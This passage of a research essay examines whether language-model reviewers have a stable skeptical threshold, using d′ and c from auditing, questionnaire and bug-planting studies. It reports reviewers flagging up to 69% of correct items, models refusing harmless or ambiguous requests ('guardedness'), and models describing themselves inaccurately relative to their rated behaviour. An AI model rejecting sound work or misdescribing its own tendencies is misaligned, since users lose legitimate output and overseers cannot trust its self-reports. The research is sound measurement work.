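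The same thing seems to happen when a model reviews work, though the evidence covers only a few models. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong (2026) ran one auditing system, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the reviewer, on ordinary code, scientific code and data files. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Work reviewed | Flawed items flagged | Correct items flagged | d′ | c |
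|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Scientific code, whole problem shown as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% | 0.67 | −0.82 |
| Scientific code, one step shown as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% | 0.97 | −0.12 |
| Data files | 46.4% | 2.9% | 1.81 | 0.99 |

The code figures count an item as flagged if any of eight readings blocked it, which raises both rates, so they may not be strictly comparable with the data figures. Some of the "correct" items also had real defects. Even so, false-alarm rates ranging from 3% to 69% make it hard to argue that this reviewer has a single level of doubt. The two middle rows cover the same programs. When the reviewer was given the whole problem as the task, it sometimes objected that one step didn't solve all of it, which was reasonable but didn't bear on whether the step was correct.

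In one of these comparisons, the ranking of the reviewers also depends on the scoring rule. Zhaohe Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with a stronger Claude model on ordinary code. Counting only objections that the reviewer graded as serious enough to block the code, Claude flagged 3.6% of flawed programs and 3.3% of correct ones. Its c was 1.82, against 0.76 for GPT, which makes Claude the more lenient reviewer. Counting any objection, Claude flagged 59.1% and 34.0%, and its c was 0.09, against 0.63 for GPT, which makes Claude the stricter one. The two models ran with different sampling settings, and the second count was exploratory, but a ranking of dispositions shouldn't reverse just because minor findings count.

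### Asking the models about themselves

A questionnaire may not reliably identify skeptical reviewers, though it would take much less work than a planted-error test. Hurtt's skepticism scale predicted auditors' behavior poorly, and a study of 25 models suggests that a version for language models would do no better.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, instead of questions written for people. Each model answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five scales with Cronbach's alphas of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the models and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the five qualities the scales were meant to measure.

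The average correlation between a model's description of itself and its rated behaviour was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), about as weak as the link for auditors. The quality nearest to doubt is "guardedness", meaning caution and a tendency to refuse ambiguous requests. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five qualities, but its correlation with self-description was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

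The models' rankings on the questionnaire's direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies (r = −0.07). So a model that answers 30 skepticism items very consistently could answer differently if the same items were written as scenarios.

Checking such a questionnaire against AI judges could also mislead someone into thinking it works. For "responsiveness", self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings of the models' behaviour but only 0.18 with people's ratings.

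Guardedness isn't the same as doubting someone else's proof, and with 25 models the margins are wide (−0.49 to 0.16 for guardedness). A skepticism questionnaire might do a little better but would probably still fail, and Contreras rules out the most obvious explanation, that the questions were written for humans.

### Whether trained doubt carries over

Another way to separate skill from disposition is to train a reviewer on planted errors in one field and test it in others. If the training makes the reviewer more doubtful in general, the reviewer should reject more work in the other fields, including sound work. If the training teaches it to recognise particular mistakes, the benefit should fade as the mistakes become less familiar.

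No published study appears to have trained a reviewer on planted errors in one field and then reported both hits and false alarms in an unrelated one. The closest is Chi and Wang's *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026). They generated chains of symbolic logic, planted an error in a middle step, recomputed the later steps so that they followed from it, and translated everything into ordinary language. Llama 3.1 8B's average ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 after they trained it on 20,000 of these examples.

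Something carried over from logic to mathematics, but the two fields are closely related, and ProcessBench's combined score doesn't show whether false alarms rose or fell.

*VeriBound* (2026) describes a case of broader transfer, FOVER, in which training on machine-checked labels for formal logic and proofs also improved the checking of mathematics and everyday-language reasoning. Its description again gives no separate false-alarm rate. OpenAI's CriticGPT, trained on bugs planted in code, also found errors in answers that weren't code, but this result doesn't show how often it raised false alarms on them.

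The evidence from code is better, and it points mostly to skill. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to write tests that catch faulty repairs, many of them made by planting bugs. They compared versions of the model on the same set of repairs.

| Training | Faulty repairs rejected | Correct repairs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
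| None | 70.0% | 32.0% | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| Imitating good examples | 73.0% | 28.0% | 1.20 | −0.01 |
| The same, then rewards for correct repairs only | 78.0% | 26.0% | 1.42 | −0.06 |
| The same, with rewards for catching faulty repairs too | 87.4% | 20.0% | 1.99 | −0.15 |

By these figures, sensitivity (d′) doubled and the threshold barely moved. The gain was smaller for less familiar mistakes. The trained model rejected 91% of repairs with the kinds of planted bug it had trained on, 84% of those with other rule-made bugs, 79% of those with bugs from an unfamiliar model, and 74% of naturally faulty repairs. It accepted 78% of correct repairs throughout, so d′ fell from about 2.1 for the familiar bugs to 1.4 for the natural ones. A general increase in doubt would not explain why the model did better on familiar bugs.

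The results are weaker on SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of coding problems less like those used in training. The reward training cut the share of faulty repairs accepted from 20.9% to 12.7%, but the share of accepted repairs that were correct rose only from 21.0% to 24.7%. If the mix of correct and faulty repairs stayed the same, the model must also have accepted about a quarter fewer of the correct ones. Some of what carried over to these problems therefore looks like a general tendency to reject repairs, whether or not they are correct.

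The training reward seems to matter a lot. In *PreciseCoder* (2026), models learned to fix bugs without ever seeing a correct program. When a 4-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for passing the tests, the share of correct programs it left alone fell from 31% to 19%. A reward for precise edits raised that share to 48%. Across models, precision on buggy code and restraint on correct code correlated at 0.87. Restraint accompanied skill here, as the ability explanation predicts.

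Gains are smaller on a wider range of tasks. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained a model to repair bugs injected into machine-learning projects. The model improved only slightly on general programming problems, and the paper describes transfer as "bounded by task paradigm".

### How the two cases compare

The best argument for a disposition comes from experiments that change a model directly. Dong and colleagues trained models to use tools more readily, with training questions only about physical situations. On six other benchmarks, c then moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored. On benchmarks without a yes-or-no answer, the shift was larger than a preference for "Yes" would explain, although in one model that preference was half to three-quarters as large as the shift. Zhou and colleagues' strict direction also acts like a control for how readily a model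 rejects. The essay graders' severity hardly varied between topics, so models seem to have settings that last longer than one question.

However, a control that moves every threshold together doesn't necessarily explain why models differ in the first place. Adding 0.5 to each of P's values in the second table would make P more lenient on proofs, code and papers, but the order of the three reviewers would still change from task to task. In the tool-use study, trained shifts carried over, but the models' initial differences mostly didn't.

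The case against a disposition rests on those failed predictions, the reshuffled essay graders and the auditing system whose false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 69% across tasks. A defender can fairly reply that none of these is a clean test. The tool-use correlations come from only 18 models, so a figure near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.47 and 0.47. The essay comparison changed the language and the rubric at the same time. Testing one auditing system on several tasks can reveal a task effect, but identifying a disposition requires comparing reviewers with each other.

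For now, the case against a general disposition is stronger. Several of these studies found that ability transfers between unlike tasks, but nobody has shown that models ranked by their thresholds keep the same order from one task to another. There is much better evidence that one version of a model keeps a steady threshold on one kind of task with similar wording, which is enough for a user who measures that threshold on their own work.

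The data needed to address the larger question would be cheap to collect, so the lack of it is a poor reason to leave the question open. Testing ten reviewers on three unlike tasks of 200 items each, with three wordings and on two dates, would produce 36,000 verdicts. Sunkavalli collected 110,571 responses for about $460. Reviews that reason at length would cost more than short grades, but a small research group could still afford the test.
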